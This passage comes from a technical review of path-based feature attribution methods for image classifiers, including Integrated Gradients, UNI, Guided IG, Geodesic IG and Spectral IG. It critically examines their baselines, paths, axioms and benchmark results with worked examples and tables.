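The output rises easily along a short path, so UNI should score well whenever its search finds a baseline with lower confidence.

The spreads fit this account. If every path either rose throughout or fell throughout, each correlation would be 1 or −1, and correlations with an average of m would have a spread of √(1 − m²). This formula gives 0.24 for ResNet-18 and 0.46 for ViT-B/16, and the reported spreads are 0.22 and 0.40. The results therefore look much as they would if about 98% of the ResNet-18 paths and 94% of the ViT paths rose and the rest fell.

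On this reading, the test mainly measures how often the search lowers the confidence. A random perturbation of the same length would probably give an average near 0, since it would raise the confidence about as often as lower it. A single step down the gradient could do about as well as UNI. Without a comparison to such a step, the result does not show that unlearning finds a better path than an ordinary adversarial step of the same size.

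The stated budget also raises doubts about whether these baselines lack any features. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of length 0.25 changes them by a root mean square of

0.25/√150,528 ≈ 0.00064.

If the values run from 0 to 1, this is about a sixth of one brightness level on the usual scale of 255. If the budget applies after the usual rescaling of the inputs, the change is about 0.04 of a level. Even if the search used the whole budget on one colour value of one pixel, it could change that value by at most a quarter of its range.

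A perturbation this small cannot remove a dog from a photograph, although Choi and colleagues describe the method as erasing salient features. The large drops in confidence on almost unchanged images suggest that it only stops the model from recognizing the dog. Choi and colleagues' preliminary test on language models has the same limitation. The method perturbs the vectors that encode the words, and when they mapped the perturbed vectors back to the nearest words, they recovered the original prompt.

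An adversarial baseline can still be useful for some questions. Sarpong and Commey list such baselines as one option when the output at the baseline is meaningful. UNI's scores could show which pixels a tiny perturbation has to change to lower the model's confidence, but this is a different question from which parts of the photograph support the class.

### Curvature along the UNI path

Choi and colleagues write that UNI's paths have much lower curvature, citing the table of rank correlations and plots of confidence along sample paths. The table cannot support this claim because rank correlation measures only order. Confidence that follows t and confidence that follows t¹⁰⁰ both have a rank correlation of 1, although the second curve is almost flat until it rises sharply near the end.

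The plots don't adjust for path length, since every path runs from t = 0 to t = 1. On a straight path of length d, the second derivative of the output in t is d² times the model's curvature in that direction. An image whose values have a root mean square of 0.5 is at a distance of about 194 from black, which is 776 times its distance from UNI's baseline. If the model were equally curved along both paths, the plotted second derivative would be about 600,000 times larger for the black baseline. UNI's curve can therefore look smooth even if the model bends sharply along the path.

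This matters for robustness, which depends on curvature per unit of distance. The numerical advantage doesn't require low model curvature, since shortening the path is enough to reduce the integration error. One could test the claim directly by estimating the Hessian norm at points along both paths and comparing the values.

### Faithfulness and attacks

Choi and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on 10,000 images, changing 10% of the pixels at a time. UNI had the highest insertion score on all six networks, with scores of 0.56 to 0.71, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 for Integrated Gradients. Blur Integrated Gradients came close on Swin-T, scoring 0.63 to UNI's 0.68. Choi and colleagues describe the improvement as especially large for insertion.

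They also used MuFidelity, which replaces random sets of pixels and correlates the change in confidence with the sum of the scores in each set. Each set covered a quarter of the image. UNI scored 0.06 to 0.18 and Integrated Gradients 0.05 to 0.11. Guided Integrated Gradients and Adversarial Gradient Integration both did better than UNI on ConvNeXt-T, and Adversarial Gradient Integration tied with UNI on two other networks.

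The reported numbers are averages of absolute correlations, so a negative correlation counts as much as a positive one. Even unrelated scores would average above zero, for example about 0.08 with 100 random sets per image. Differences of a few hundredths near this level are hard to interpret, even when the averages cover many images.

The faithfulness tables omit the most relevant control, which is ranking pixels by the absolute value of the plain gradient. If UNI's short perturbation points roughly down the gradient, each pixel's score is nearly proportional to its squared gradient, so UNI ranks pixels in almost the same order as this control.

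Dropping the signs of the attributions can improve insertion scores. In Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark, the plain gradient's average insertion score was 0.244 with signs and 0.346 without, while Integrated Gradients from a black baseline scored 0.277. The gradient's deletion score got slightly worse without signs, going from 0.254 to 0.280. An effect of this size could explain part of UNI's lead, though not all of it, and that part would not be due to unlearning.

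For the robustness test, Choi and colleagues altered each image to change its attribution as much as possible without changing the predicted class. The attack takes a single gradient step and can change every value by up to 8/255. They then compared the pixel rankings before and after the attack:

| Network | UNI, rank correlation | Integrated Gradients, rank correlation | UNI, shared top 1,000 pixels | Integrated Gradients, shared top 1,000 pixels |
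|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.271 | 0.088 | 37.3% | 20.0% |
| EfficientNet-v2-S | 0.302 | 0.009 | 39.4% | 17.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.292 | 0.010 | 34.8% | 15.0% |
| VGG-16 | 0.290 | 0.143 | 35.7% | 25.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.319 | 0.018 | 40.7% | 17.1% |
| Swin-T | 0.271 | 0.088 | 37.3% | 20.0% |

UNI does best throughout, but a correlation of 0.3 is still low, and the attack replaces around 60% of its top 1,000 pixels. The ResNet-18 and Swin-T rows are identical, as they are for the other three methods in the paper's tables. Results from two such different networks are unlikely to match to the last digit on every method, so at least one row is probably a copying error and the evidence covers at most five networks.

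The attack also moves the image much farther than the perturbation that creates the baseline. A change of 8/255 in every value has a length of about 12, which is 49 times UNI's default distance if both use the same scale. UNI then computes a new baseline for each attacked image. To account for this, an attacker trying to fool UNI would have to differentiate through the unlearning step and the ten search steps. If the attack treated the baseline as fixed, it was weaker against UNI than against Integrated Gradients, whose baseline is fixed.

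Choi and colleagues used UNI baselines for attribution patching in language models. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if an internal activation were replaced with its value at a baseline. Over 100 prompts, the distance between the estimated and measured changes was about half as large with UNI baselines as with random ones (3.12 against 6.64 on Pythia-1B, and 5.25 against 10.17 on Llama-3.2-1B). But if the baseline is very close to the input, both changes are small, and so is the distance between them. Dividing the distance by the size of the measured changes would give a fairer comparison.

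### Later comparisons of baselines

More recent studies test baseline choice without running these three methods. In *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) build on Akhtar and Jalwana's argument that no baseline suits every image. They draw five to ten baselines for each image and compute Integrated Gradients from each one. For each baseline, they count how many top-ranked pixels they must remove to halve the class score, and they give more weight to baselines with lower counts.

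Compared with Expected Gradients, this weighting lowered the deletion score by 24% to 35% on six networks, for example from 0.045 to 0.029 on ResNet-50. The comparison is partly circular, because one removal test sets the weights and another measures the result. Overlap with the object's outline, which the weighting did not use, also improved on ResNet-50, from 0.390 to 0.447. This supports the idea that some baselines suit an image better than others. Tran and colleagues did not examine whether the better baselines were closer to the image.

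Kavak and Wachinger found that a distant baseline unrelated to the image can do very well. Averaged over three datasets and two networks, replacing the black baseline with clipped Gaussian noise lowered the deletion score from 0.264 to 0.127 and raised the insertion score from 0.277 to 0.347. Both baselines used a straight path with 100 steps. Averaging over 16 noise baselines further improved deletion to 0.090 and insertion to 0.458, but required 16 times as many gradients.

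Akhtar and Jalwana had found the opposite, with noise scoring 18% to 36% lower than black. The two studies use different images and networks, and Kavak and Wachinger fill removed pixels with the average colour of the training set. The choice of filling alone could change which baseline looks best.

Kavak and Wachinger also tested whether a baseline should be specific to its image. They ran image generators backwards to find a noise image corresponding to each photograph, and used it as the baseline for a straight-line path. Then they shuffled these baselines among the photographs. Shuffling improved the deletion score in all twelve combinations of dataset, network and generator. Across all nine measures, the shuffled baselines did significantly better in 33 of 96 tests, and the matching ones did significantly better in 7.

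This result weakens the general claim that a good baseline must be specific to the image, but it doesn't refute UNI, because these noise images are far from the photographs. A corresponding control for UNI would add the perturbation found for one photograph to a different one. If the scores stayed equally good, searching for a separate perturbation for each image would be unnecessary.

The effect of a baseline can also depend on the network. Myana and colleagues tested different baselines with their own path method. Uniform noise reduced the overlap with the object by 31% on EVA-02, a vision transformer, but gave the best overlap of any baseline on ResNet-101. Constant colours gave nearly the same fidelity scores as black on both networks, whereas in Akhtar and Jalwana's tests the average pixel value was clearly better. A result for one attribution method and network may therefore not hold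 for another.

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) proposes judging an attribution by its error against the quantity it is meant to explain, instead of by tests that remove pixels. For a path method, that quantity is the difference in output between the input and the baseline. Such a test would detect the completeness error that Akhtar and Jalwana's filter introduces, but it could not identify the best baseline, because the target changes with the baseline. For the saturated function used earlier, the baselines 0 and 1.5 both have zero error, although only the baseline 0 gives the feature a nonzero attribution.

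## Benchmark tests of methods that bend the path

Bending the path between fixed endpoints only shifts credit between features, and researchers disagree about where the path should go. Some route it away from regions where the gradient is large, while others route it through them because those regions determine the model's decision.

### Guided Integrated Gradients

Heat maps from Integrated Gradients often show high scores scattered across the background. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) traced part of this noise to the straight path. Along the line from a black image to a photograph, the gradient's magnitude was about ten times the output's slope in the direction of the path. In the paper's example, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, but the gradient stayed large, so pixels that did not affect the total kept receiving attribution. This attribution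 built up rather than cancelling out because gradients at different steps were correlated.

They define the noise of a path as

N(γ) = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂F/∂xᵢ · dγᵢ/dt| dt.

Finding the path with the least noise would require knowing the gradient everywhere, so they use a greedy method instead:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point, starting from the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their input values, pick the 10% with the smallest partial derivatives in absolute value.
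3. Move only those pixels towards their input values.
4. Repeat until the image matches the input.

A small function shows how bending the path can help. Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 5x₁(1 − x₁)x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Here x₂ affects the output only when x₁ is strictly between 0 and 1. On the straight line, the attribution to x₂ is 5∫₀¹ t(1 − t) dt = 5/6, and the attribution to x₁ is the remaining 1/6. At the baseline, the partial derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, so Guided IG changes x₂ first, while it has no effect, and then x₁. The resulting attributions are (1, 0), which is sensible if each feature is either present or absent. However, the path is not output-monotone, because the output rises to 1.8 and then falls to 1.

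Guided IG's path is feature-monotone, but its intermediate images mix pixels that have reached their final values with pixels that have not, so they may not resemble anything in the training data. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues made the path pass through anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight line. With more anchors, the method gets closer to Integrated Gradients.

The main test of Guided IG measured how well attribution scores picked out the pixels that people had marked as the object, with 0.5 as chance level. With a black baseline and no anchors, Guided IG scored 0.705 to 0.712 on three ImageNet networks, compared with 0.629 to 0.669 for Integrated Gradients and 0.61 for a simple edge detector. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's internal activations, did better than all of them, at 0.755 to 0.776. On 165 retinal images, Guided IG scored 0.619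 without anchors, below both Integrated Gradients (0.833) and the edge detector (0.643), but 0.863 with 20 anchors.

A second test revealed the highest-ranked regions of an image first and recorded how quickly the class probability recovered. In the results below, every method averaged over a black and a white baseline:

| Method | ImageNet (Inception), object overlap | ImageNet (Inception), probability recovery | Open Images (ResNet), object overlap | Open Images (ResNet), probability recovery |
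|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.667 | 0.499 | 0.572 | 0.694 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.738 | 0.516 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.714 | 0.546 | 0.639 | 0.701 |
| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.706 | 0.551 | 0.634 | 0.734 |

Only the path differs between the rows, so the differences are not due to the baseline. On ImageNet, adding anchors lowers the overlap with the object but speeds up the recovery of the probability. On Open Images, the path without anchors overlaps more with the object than the straight line does, but recovers the probability more slowly. Measuring overlap also assumes that the model relies on the object, so a correct explanation of a model that relies on the background would score badly.

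The benefit of bending the path also depended on the baseline. On Open Images, Guided IG without anchors improved the overlap by 0.073 with a black baseline but by only 0.007 with two random baselines.

Kapishnikov and colleagues also tested closed loops. Each loop started at an image, passed through two random points and returned to the image, and they took zero as the correct total attribution for every pixel. Guided IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than that of Integrated Gradients. But a method that split each change in output equally among all pixels would have no error, because the changes around a loop cancel. The test therefore can't show whether a method credits the right pixels.

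### Shortest paths under a distance from the model

Salek and Enguehard replace the greedy rule with a shortest path. Let J be the row of partial derivatives of F at a point. Their distance gives a small step δ the length

√(δᵀJᵀJδ) = |J·δ|,

which is the change in output that the step causes, to first order. The length of a path is then ∫|dF/dt| dt, the sum of all rises and falls of the output. Geodesic Integrated Gradients integrates along the shortest path under this distance. Movement across a flat region costs nothing, while climbing a hill and coming down again costs twice its height, so the path goes round hills where it can.

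Salek and Enguehard conclude that the path avoids regions with large gradients as far as possible. But the distance depends only on the slope in the direction of travel. For F = 100(x₁ − x₂), moving along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) adds nothing to the distance, although the gradient has length 141 and the scores are (100, −100). Guided IG's measure of noise would be 200. The path also can't avoid the rise from the baseline's output to the input's output, however steep that rise is.

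Two methods approximate the shortest path. The first, used when there are few features, samples a few thousand points, connects each to its nearest neighbours and finds the shortest route through the resulting weighted graph. Images have too many dimensions for this, so the second method uses stochastic variational inference to adjust a continuous path until it avoids large gradients. The second method therefore penalizes large gradients more directly than the distance itself does.

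The synthetic test of Geodesic IG used 10,000 points in two interlocking crescents and a small ReLU network that classified them. The network's output was nearly flat except at the boundary between the crescents. For some points, the straight line from the baseline (−0.5, −0.5) ran mostly through this steep boundary region, and Integrated Gradients gave one coordinate a large positive score and the other a large negative one. Geodesic IG gave nearly the same scores to all points well inside a crescent.

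Paths can move through flat regions without penalty, which can explain this result. Once a path has crossed the boundary, it can reach any point on the plateau without changing any score, so all these points can share one crossing. The scores are then constant within the flat region, as weak dependence requires. Salek and Enguehard assume that each coordinate is equally important at every point in a crescent. Completeness requires only that the scores have the same sum at each point, and how that sum is divided among the coordinates still depends on where the paths cross the boundary.

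Their no-cancellation axiom, which they claim holds if and only if the path is shortest, requires

Σᵢ |Φᵢ| = |F(x) − F(x′)|.

With the distance as defined, functions used earlier give counterexamples to both directions of the equivalence between being a shortest path and satisfying the axiom. For 2x₁ − x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is a shortest path because the output rises steadily from 0 to 1, but the absolute scores add up to 3, which violates the axiom. On the symmetric well, the diagonal satisfies the axiom with scores of (1, 1), but it is not a shortest path because the output falls and then rises again.

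Geodesic IG did best on two measures of how far a ConvNeXt network's confidence falls when the highest-ranked pixels in Pascal VOC 2012 photographs are masked. In one example with a black baseline, it highlights black jets that Integrated Gradients does not. A feature-monotone path would give the jets' black pixels zero credit because they already match the baseline, so the Geodesic IG path must brighten them and then darken them again. As in the earlier detour example, their credit depends on how far the path takes them from black.

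### Paths that stay near realistic data

Staying close to realistic data is a separate condition from proximity. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images. This part is often called the data manifold, and a path can stay near it even if its baseline is far from the input.

Suppose that all realistic inputs lie on a circle of radius 1, with the baseline at (−1, 0) and the input at (1, 0). The straight line passes through the centre, which is the point inside the circle farthest from the data. A path along either half of the circle stays on the data, but x₂ moves away from zero and returns, so the path is not feature-monotone. For F = x₁x₂, the straight line gives scores of (0, 0), the upper half gives (π/2, −π/2), and the lower half gives (−π/2, π/2). The two halves are equally realistic and equally long, so neither closeness to the data nor length is a reason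 to prefer one over the other.

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and decodes them. The method follows the shortest path between two codes in the curved geometry of the code space, and the decoder turns each point on the path into an image. As Martino and Tschiatschek point out, the attribution then depends on a generator as well as on the classifier. If the decoder does not reproduce the photograph exactly, the scores add up to the classifier's output for the reconstruction rather than for the photograph. The paper trains its classifier on such reconstructions, which reduces the mismatch but would not help with an existing classifier.

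A user study in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) provides some evidence that people prefer attributions that lie along the manifold. Participants compared images without knowing that they came from explanations. On handwritten digits, they found the part of an attribution along the manifold more structured than the part perpendicular to it. The study tested the direction of the scores rather than the path, and a map can look structured without being faithful to the model.

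Kim, Lim and colleagues tested Manifold IG in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. They measured the insertion score minus the deletion score on three datasets and three networks. Manifold IG scored worse than Integrated Gradients in seven of the nine cases, and the two never differed by more than 0.025. They ran the shortest-path search for only two iterations, so a longer search might have given a different result.

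The same team also developed Manifold-Aligned Guided IG (2026), which combines Guided IG's way of choosing features with a path close to the manifold, to avoid steep regions and keep the images along the path realistic. These aims can conflict because Guided IG changes a few pixels at a time, whereas a realistic image usually requires neighbouring pixels to change together. Diffusion and flow models offer other ways to keep a path realistic.

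### Paths that look for steep directions

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, argue that a good path should leave the flat part of the output as quickly as possible, because noisy scores build up there. IG² therefore starts at the input and works backwards:

1. Pick a reference image from another class.
2. Change the input in the direction that most quickly brings the network's internal representation closer to that of the reference.
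3. Repeat, and use the last image as the baseline.
4. Integrate the gradients of the explained class along the resulting path, then average the scores over several references.

A steep path can also achieve Guided IG's aim of reducing noise, although it looks like the opposite of Guided IG's approach. The noise N(γ) is at least |F(x) − F(x′)|, with equality when all contributions have the same sign. On a path of steepest ascent, as in the earlier example with a baseline in the direction of steepest fall, no contribution is negative, so the noise is minimal. Guided IG can't generally take such a path, because steepest descent from a photograph is unlikely to end at a black image. IG² avoids this problem by using the endpoint of the descent as the baseline.

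Exact steepest ascent would also hide all evidence against the class, because no score could be negative. IG² does not follow steepest ascent exactly because it uses the gradient of a distance between internal representations. Its scores can therefore be negative, but it does not guarantee minimal noise.

The low-curvature argument favours the opposite choice of path. By the earlier bound, a shorter and steeper route through the same rise in output must have more curvature, so it needs more integration steps and its scores may be less stable. These are reasons to compute the integral carefully, but they don't justify using a path on a flat stretch, which leaves the decision out of the explanation.

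Zhuo and Ge illustrate their method, IG², with max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 3). On the straight line from (0, 0), x₁ is always the larger term and gets all the credit. IG² follows steepest descent from the input to (0, 1) and also gives credit to x₂. Its path first lowers x₁ to 2 and then follows the kink where x₁ = x₂ − 1. The function has no gradient there, so the division of credit depends on the step size and on how the software handles ties.

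On ImageNet with an Inception-v3 network, IG² reached an object overlap of 0.805, compared with 0.536 for Integrated Gradients and 0.599 for Guided IG. It needs about 20 times as many gradients as a method with a single baseline. It also changes both the path and the baseline, so Zhuo and Ge ran an ablation on wafer maps, which show defects in semiconductor wafers:

| Path | Baseline | Overlap with the defect | Insertion | Deletion |
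|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Black | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight | IG² | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG | Black | 0.758 | 0.789 | 0.050 |
| Guided IG | IG² | 0.781 | 0.819 | 0.037 |
| IG² | IG² | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

Switching from a black baseline to the IG² baseline accounts for 97% of the total gain in overlap and 80% of the gain in deletion. The path accounts for 81% of the gain in insertion. Guided IG's path improves overlap when the baseline is black but reduces it when the IG² baseline is used, so whether a path helps can depend on the baseline.

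### Concentrating the credit

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, choose the path whose attribution scores have the largest variance, a rule they call the Concentration Principle. With three features, they would choose a path that gives scores of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) over one that gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

Searching all possible orders of the pixels would take too long, so the Salient Manipulation Path method is greedy and at each step moves the pixels with the largest product of gradient and remaining displacement. The argument for this choice models the running total of the scores as Brownian motion, a random process with independent steps, which makes the scores of different pixels nearly independent when there are many pixels. An improved version limits the size of each step and averages the gradient over recent steps. In both versions,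 the path is feature-monotone and favours a rising output but doesn't guarantee one.

In the earlier example of x₁x₂ from (0.001, 0) to (1, 1), Guided IG gives (0, 1). The original Salient Manipulation Path, which moves one feature at a time, starts with x₂ and gives (0.999, 0.001). With very small steps, it keeps switching between the features, stays close to the diagonal and gives about (1/2, 1/2). Limiting the step size is meant to make the integral more accurate, but here it also changes the path and removes the concentrated attribution the method was supposed to produce.

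Zhang and colleagues reported the best deletion and insertion scores among 12 methods and their own two versions on each of three datasets. The test and the method have much in common, however, since both add or remove pixels in order of their effect on the output. The full method uses one path from the photograph to a black image and another from a blurred copy to the photograph, then adds their scores. On 100 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, the two directions gave very different results:

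| Path | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph to black image | 0.108 | 0.659 |
| Blurred image to photograph | 0.199 | 1.330 |
| Both | 0.159 | 1.056 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.197 | 0.725 |

Scores can exceed 1 because they express the logit as a fraction of its original value. Each direction does best on the test it resembles. The deletion test ends with a black image and the insertion test starts from a blurred one, so each direction's baseline also matches its test. When Zhang and colleagues used black for both directions, with smaller steps, the insertion score fell from 1.130 to 0.779, not far above the score for Integrated Gradients, and the deletion score worsened from 0.218 to 0.254.

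Smaller steps also worsened the deletion score, which rose from 0.159 to 0.279 as the limit on each step shrank from 1/10 to 1/200 of the total movement. At the smallest limit, the method did much worse than Integrated Gradients. Some of the method's advantage on this test therefore depends on coarse steps.

On a test that checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, the improved version was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for Integrated Gradients and 72.8% for Guided IG. RISE, which masks random parts of the image and uses no path, reached 87.3%.

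### Coarse structure before fine detail

Spectral Integrated Gradients (May 2026) decides the order of the changes from the image alone. For each colour channel, it treats the difference between input and baseline as a matrix and splits it by singular value decomposition:

x − x′ = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

The first few terms give the closest approximation possible with that many terms. In photographs, they usually capture large shapes, while later terms add texture and noise. The path introduces the largest terms first, with some overlap. By default, the largest term grows during the first 40% of the path, and the smallest terms grow only during the last 40%.

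Kim and colleagues write that changing only the path preserves the full axiomatic guarantees of Integrated Gradients. Completeness does survive, but feature-monotonicity and the usual symmetry property do not. Suppose a black 2 × 2 image turns into one with the pixel values

| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

The first term of the decomposition is approximately

| | |
|---|---|
| 1.17 | 0.72 |
| 0.72 | 0.45 |

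If the path adds one term after the other, the bottom-right pixel rises to 0.45 and returns to black, so it can get credit even though it is the same in both images. The top-left pixel overshoots its final value. If the model multiplies the two top pixels, their scores are 0.28 and 0.72, although their roles, baseline values and input values are identical. Kim and colleagues prove a different symmetry, which concerns rotations and reflections of the whole image.

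The method had the highest insertion score minus deletion score in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network. It took 1.2 seconds per image, compared with 1.0 for Integrated Gradients and about 12 for the Salient Manipulation Path. Its lead depended heavily on the baseline, however. On 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-18, the results were:

| Path | Black baseline | Mean-colour baseline | Blurred baseline |
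|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With a blurred baseline, the spectral path is only 0.010 ahead of the straight line, and Guided IG does worse than the straight line. Replacing the black baseline with a blurred one improves the straight line's score by 0.148. Some of the curved paths' advantage with a black baseline may therefore come from compensating for a poor baseline.

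The ablations also make the coarse-to-fine explanation doubtful. Kim and colleagues replaced the singular terms with a discrete cosine transform, which also adds coarse structure first because it orders detail by frequency. The average score fell from 0.405 to 0.273, slightly below Integrated Gradients' average of 0.288 in their main results. They conclude that adapting the terms to each image matters more than the coarse-to-fine order alone. On text, where large singular values need not correspond to meaning, the default setting did worse than Integrated Gradients in three of four cases.

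Explaining the logit instead of the class probability, a choice unrelated to the path, lowered the method's score by an average of 0.129, slightly more than its average lead over Integrated Gradients.

### Why these benchmarks do not identify the right condition

None of these methods requires a baseline close to the input, and none generally has weak dependence. They differ on the other conditions:

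| Method | Feature-monotone | Output-monotone | Gradients sought | Intermediate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | Yes | Not ensured | Small | Patchwork of pixels |
| Geodesic IG | Not ensured | Yes, if the path is exactly shortest and a rising path exists | Small where avoidable | Not controlled |
| Manifold IG | Not ensured | Not ensured | No preference | Produced by a generator |
| Salient Manipulation Path | Yes | Favoured | Large | Patchwork of pixels |
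| IG² | Not ensured | Favoured | Large | Altered photographs |
| Spectral IG | Not ensured | Not ensured | No preference | Coarse versions of the input |

If one of these conditions were decisive, the methods that meet it should do well on most measures. Kim and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 shows no such pattern:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD | Highest score on object | Overlap with bounding box |
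|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.151 | 0.558 | 0.494 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.176 | 0.606 | 0.459 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.150 | 0.555 | 0.494 |
| Salient Manipulation Path | 0.288 | 0.120 | 0.509 | 0.393 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.142 | 0.536 | 0.487 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.267 | 0.676 | 0.508 |

ROAD fills in removed pixels so that the shape of the gap reveals less about the object. It then compares removing the least important pixels first with removing the most important first. Higher values are better in every column.

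The Salient Manipulation Path ranks second on insertion minus deletion and last on the other three measures. Guided IG beats Integrated Gradients on three measures and loses on the fourth. Both paths are feature-monotone, as is the straight line used by Integrated Gradients, so monotonicity can't explain the differences. Spectral IG ranks first on all four measures without enforcing any of the conditions, but its inventors ran the test, and its lead on insertion minus deletion almost disappears with a blurred baseline.

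Results also vary between datasets. With the same type of network on photographs of flowers, IG² scored 0.019 on insertion minus deletion, about what a random order would get, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.177. With a VGG-16 on photographs of pets, IG² scored 0.606 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.526. IG² is sensitive to the choice of reference and step size, so these settings may explain some of the variation.

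Apart from plots for a few example images, the comparison does not report how often the output falls along each path, how much the gradient changes or how realistic the intermediate images are. Without these measurements, readers can't tell whether a method scores well because it satisfies a condition, even one it was designed to satisfy.

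## Experiments that change the path and hold its endpoints fixed

A method that takes its path from an image generator usually takes its baseline from the generator too. If it beats Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, either the new path or the new baseline could be responsible. Changing the path with the baseline fixed only moves credit between features, whereas a new baseline changes the total to be explained. Kavak and Wachinger separate the two effects by keeping the baseline and setting the deviation ξ from the straight line to zero.

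Two diffusion-based methods also have problems that benchmark scores would not reveal. DDPath, as published, averages gradients without multiplying them by the change in the features, so for F(x) = x between 0 and 1/2 it returns 1 instead of 1/2. DiffIG is evaluated on nearly the same insertion-minus-deletion measure used to train its path guidance, though it still keeps 96% to 99% of its best score without that guidance.

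### How credit moves between features

Let H(s, t) be a family of paths that bends gradually as s increases, while both ends stay fixed. For a smooth model, differentiating feature i's score with respect to s and integrating by parts gives

dΦᵢ/ds = Σ_{j≠i} ∫₀¹ ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ · (∂Hⱼ/∂s · ∂Hᵢ/∂t − ∂Hⱼ/∂t · ∂Hᵢ/∂s) dt.

The bracket measures the signed area that the path sweeps out in the plane of features i and j. Swapping i and j reverses its sign, so feature j loses whatever feature i gains through their interaction.

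For example, take F = x₁x₂ and bend the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) into

H(s, t) = (t + s·t(1 − t), t − s·t(1 − t)).

The mixed derivative is 1, and the bracket for feature 1 is −2t(1 − t), which integrates to −1/3. Feature 1 therefore receives an attribution of 1/2 − s/3. At s = 1, the attributions are (1/6, 5/6).

Cheng (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, proves the corresponding result for two separate paths. If the paths share their endpoints and together bound a surface, the difference in a feature's score is the integral, over that surface, of the model's mixed second derivatives involving that feature. This extends the two-feature result of Ward and colleagues to any number of features. Cheng also proves, conversely, that a smooth model on a box must be additive if no feature's score depends on the path between any pair of endpoints. For a particular pair of paths, the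 interactions can still cancel, as they did for the symmetric well.

In a ReLU network, the mixed derivatives are zero inside each linear region, so bending the path changes the attributions only if it changes where the path crosses the borders between regions. For example, if the function is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a feature-monotone path that crosses the border at (a, 1 − a) attributes 1 − a to x₁ and a to x₂.

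### Choosing a path by optimal transport

A generative flow is a velocity field that gradually carries random noise to realistic images. Following it backwards from a photograph leads to a noise image, which can serve as the baseline, and the route between them can serve as the path. Many flows connect the same noise to the same images. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, choose the one with the least kinetic action, which is the average squared speed of the moving images, added up over time. (This is a different team from the one behind the Salient Manipulation Path.)

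Zhang and colleagues favor the rule because it does not use the gradients of the model being explained. They want to keep choosing the path separate from computing the scores along it, whereas Guided IG and Geodesic IG use those gradients for both steps.

By a standard theorem of optimal transport, the flow with the least action pairs noise images with photographs to minimize the average squared distance within pairs. It then moves each noise image to its partner in a straight line at constant speed. The ideal method is therefore Integrated Gradients with a matched baseline, as Zhang and colleagues point out. In theory, transport determines the baseline and leaves the path straight.

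Suppose the noise for one feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The matched baseline for x is then (x − 3)/2. An input of 5 has baseline 1, so for F(x) = x the feature scores 4. If we halve the unit of measurement, the same input becomes 10, the data have mean 6 and standard deviation 4, and the baseline is again 1. That is 0.5 in the old units, so the score in those units rises to 4.5. The comparison therefore depends on the units unless we also rescale the noise.

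Low action is also an unreliable sign of a good path. Kavak and Wachinger split the action into three parts: the least possible action, the extra cost of imperfect pairing, and the energy of the deviation ξ. The last part includes changes of speed along a straight line, which do not affect attributions. For example, moving along the line as t¹⁰ instead of t multiplies the action by 100/19, or about 5.3.

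### A uniqueness theorem and a stability bound

Zhang and colleagues prove that once the path is fixed, the path integral is the only acceptable way to divide the credit. Let

hᵢ(t) = ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · dγᵢ/dt

be feature i's contribution to the change in output at time t. They require completeness and linearity, a score of zero for a feature whose hᵢ is always zero, and scores that do not depend on speed. They also require feature i's score to depend on the model only through hᵢ, and to do so continuously.

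The proof also assumes that for any hᵢ some model can produce, there is a model with the same hᵢ and no contribution from any other feature. In that model, every other feature scores zero, so by completeness feature i's score is the whole change in output, ∫₀¹ hᵢ(t) dt. Since the score depends only on hᵢ, it has this value in every model with the same hᵢ. The assumption can fail for a path that crosses itself, because a smooth model has the same gradient both times the path passes through the crossing.

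The theorem doesn't require a feature-monotone path, unlike the theorem on averages by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. But its result depends heavily on the requirement that the score depend only on hᵢ. This requirement excludes Integrated Decision Gradients, for example, which weights each feature's contribution by the slope of the output, and that slope depends on the contributions of all the other features. A user who likes such weights has little reason to accept the requirement. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one path to another.

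The stability result concerns errors in the flow, which a neural network has to learn. Suppose the learned velocity differs from the ideal velocity by at most ε near the path. The learned path then strays from the ideal path by at most e^L·ε, where L limits how quickly the velocity changes from place to place. Each feature's score changes by at most

[G·(L·e^L + 1) + V·H·e^L]·ε,

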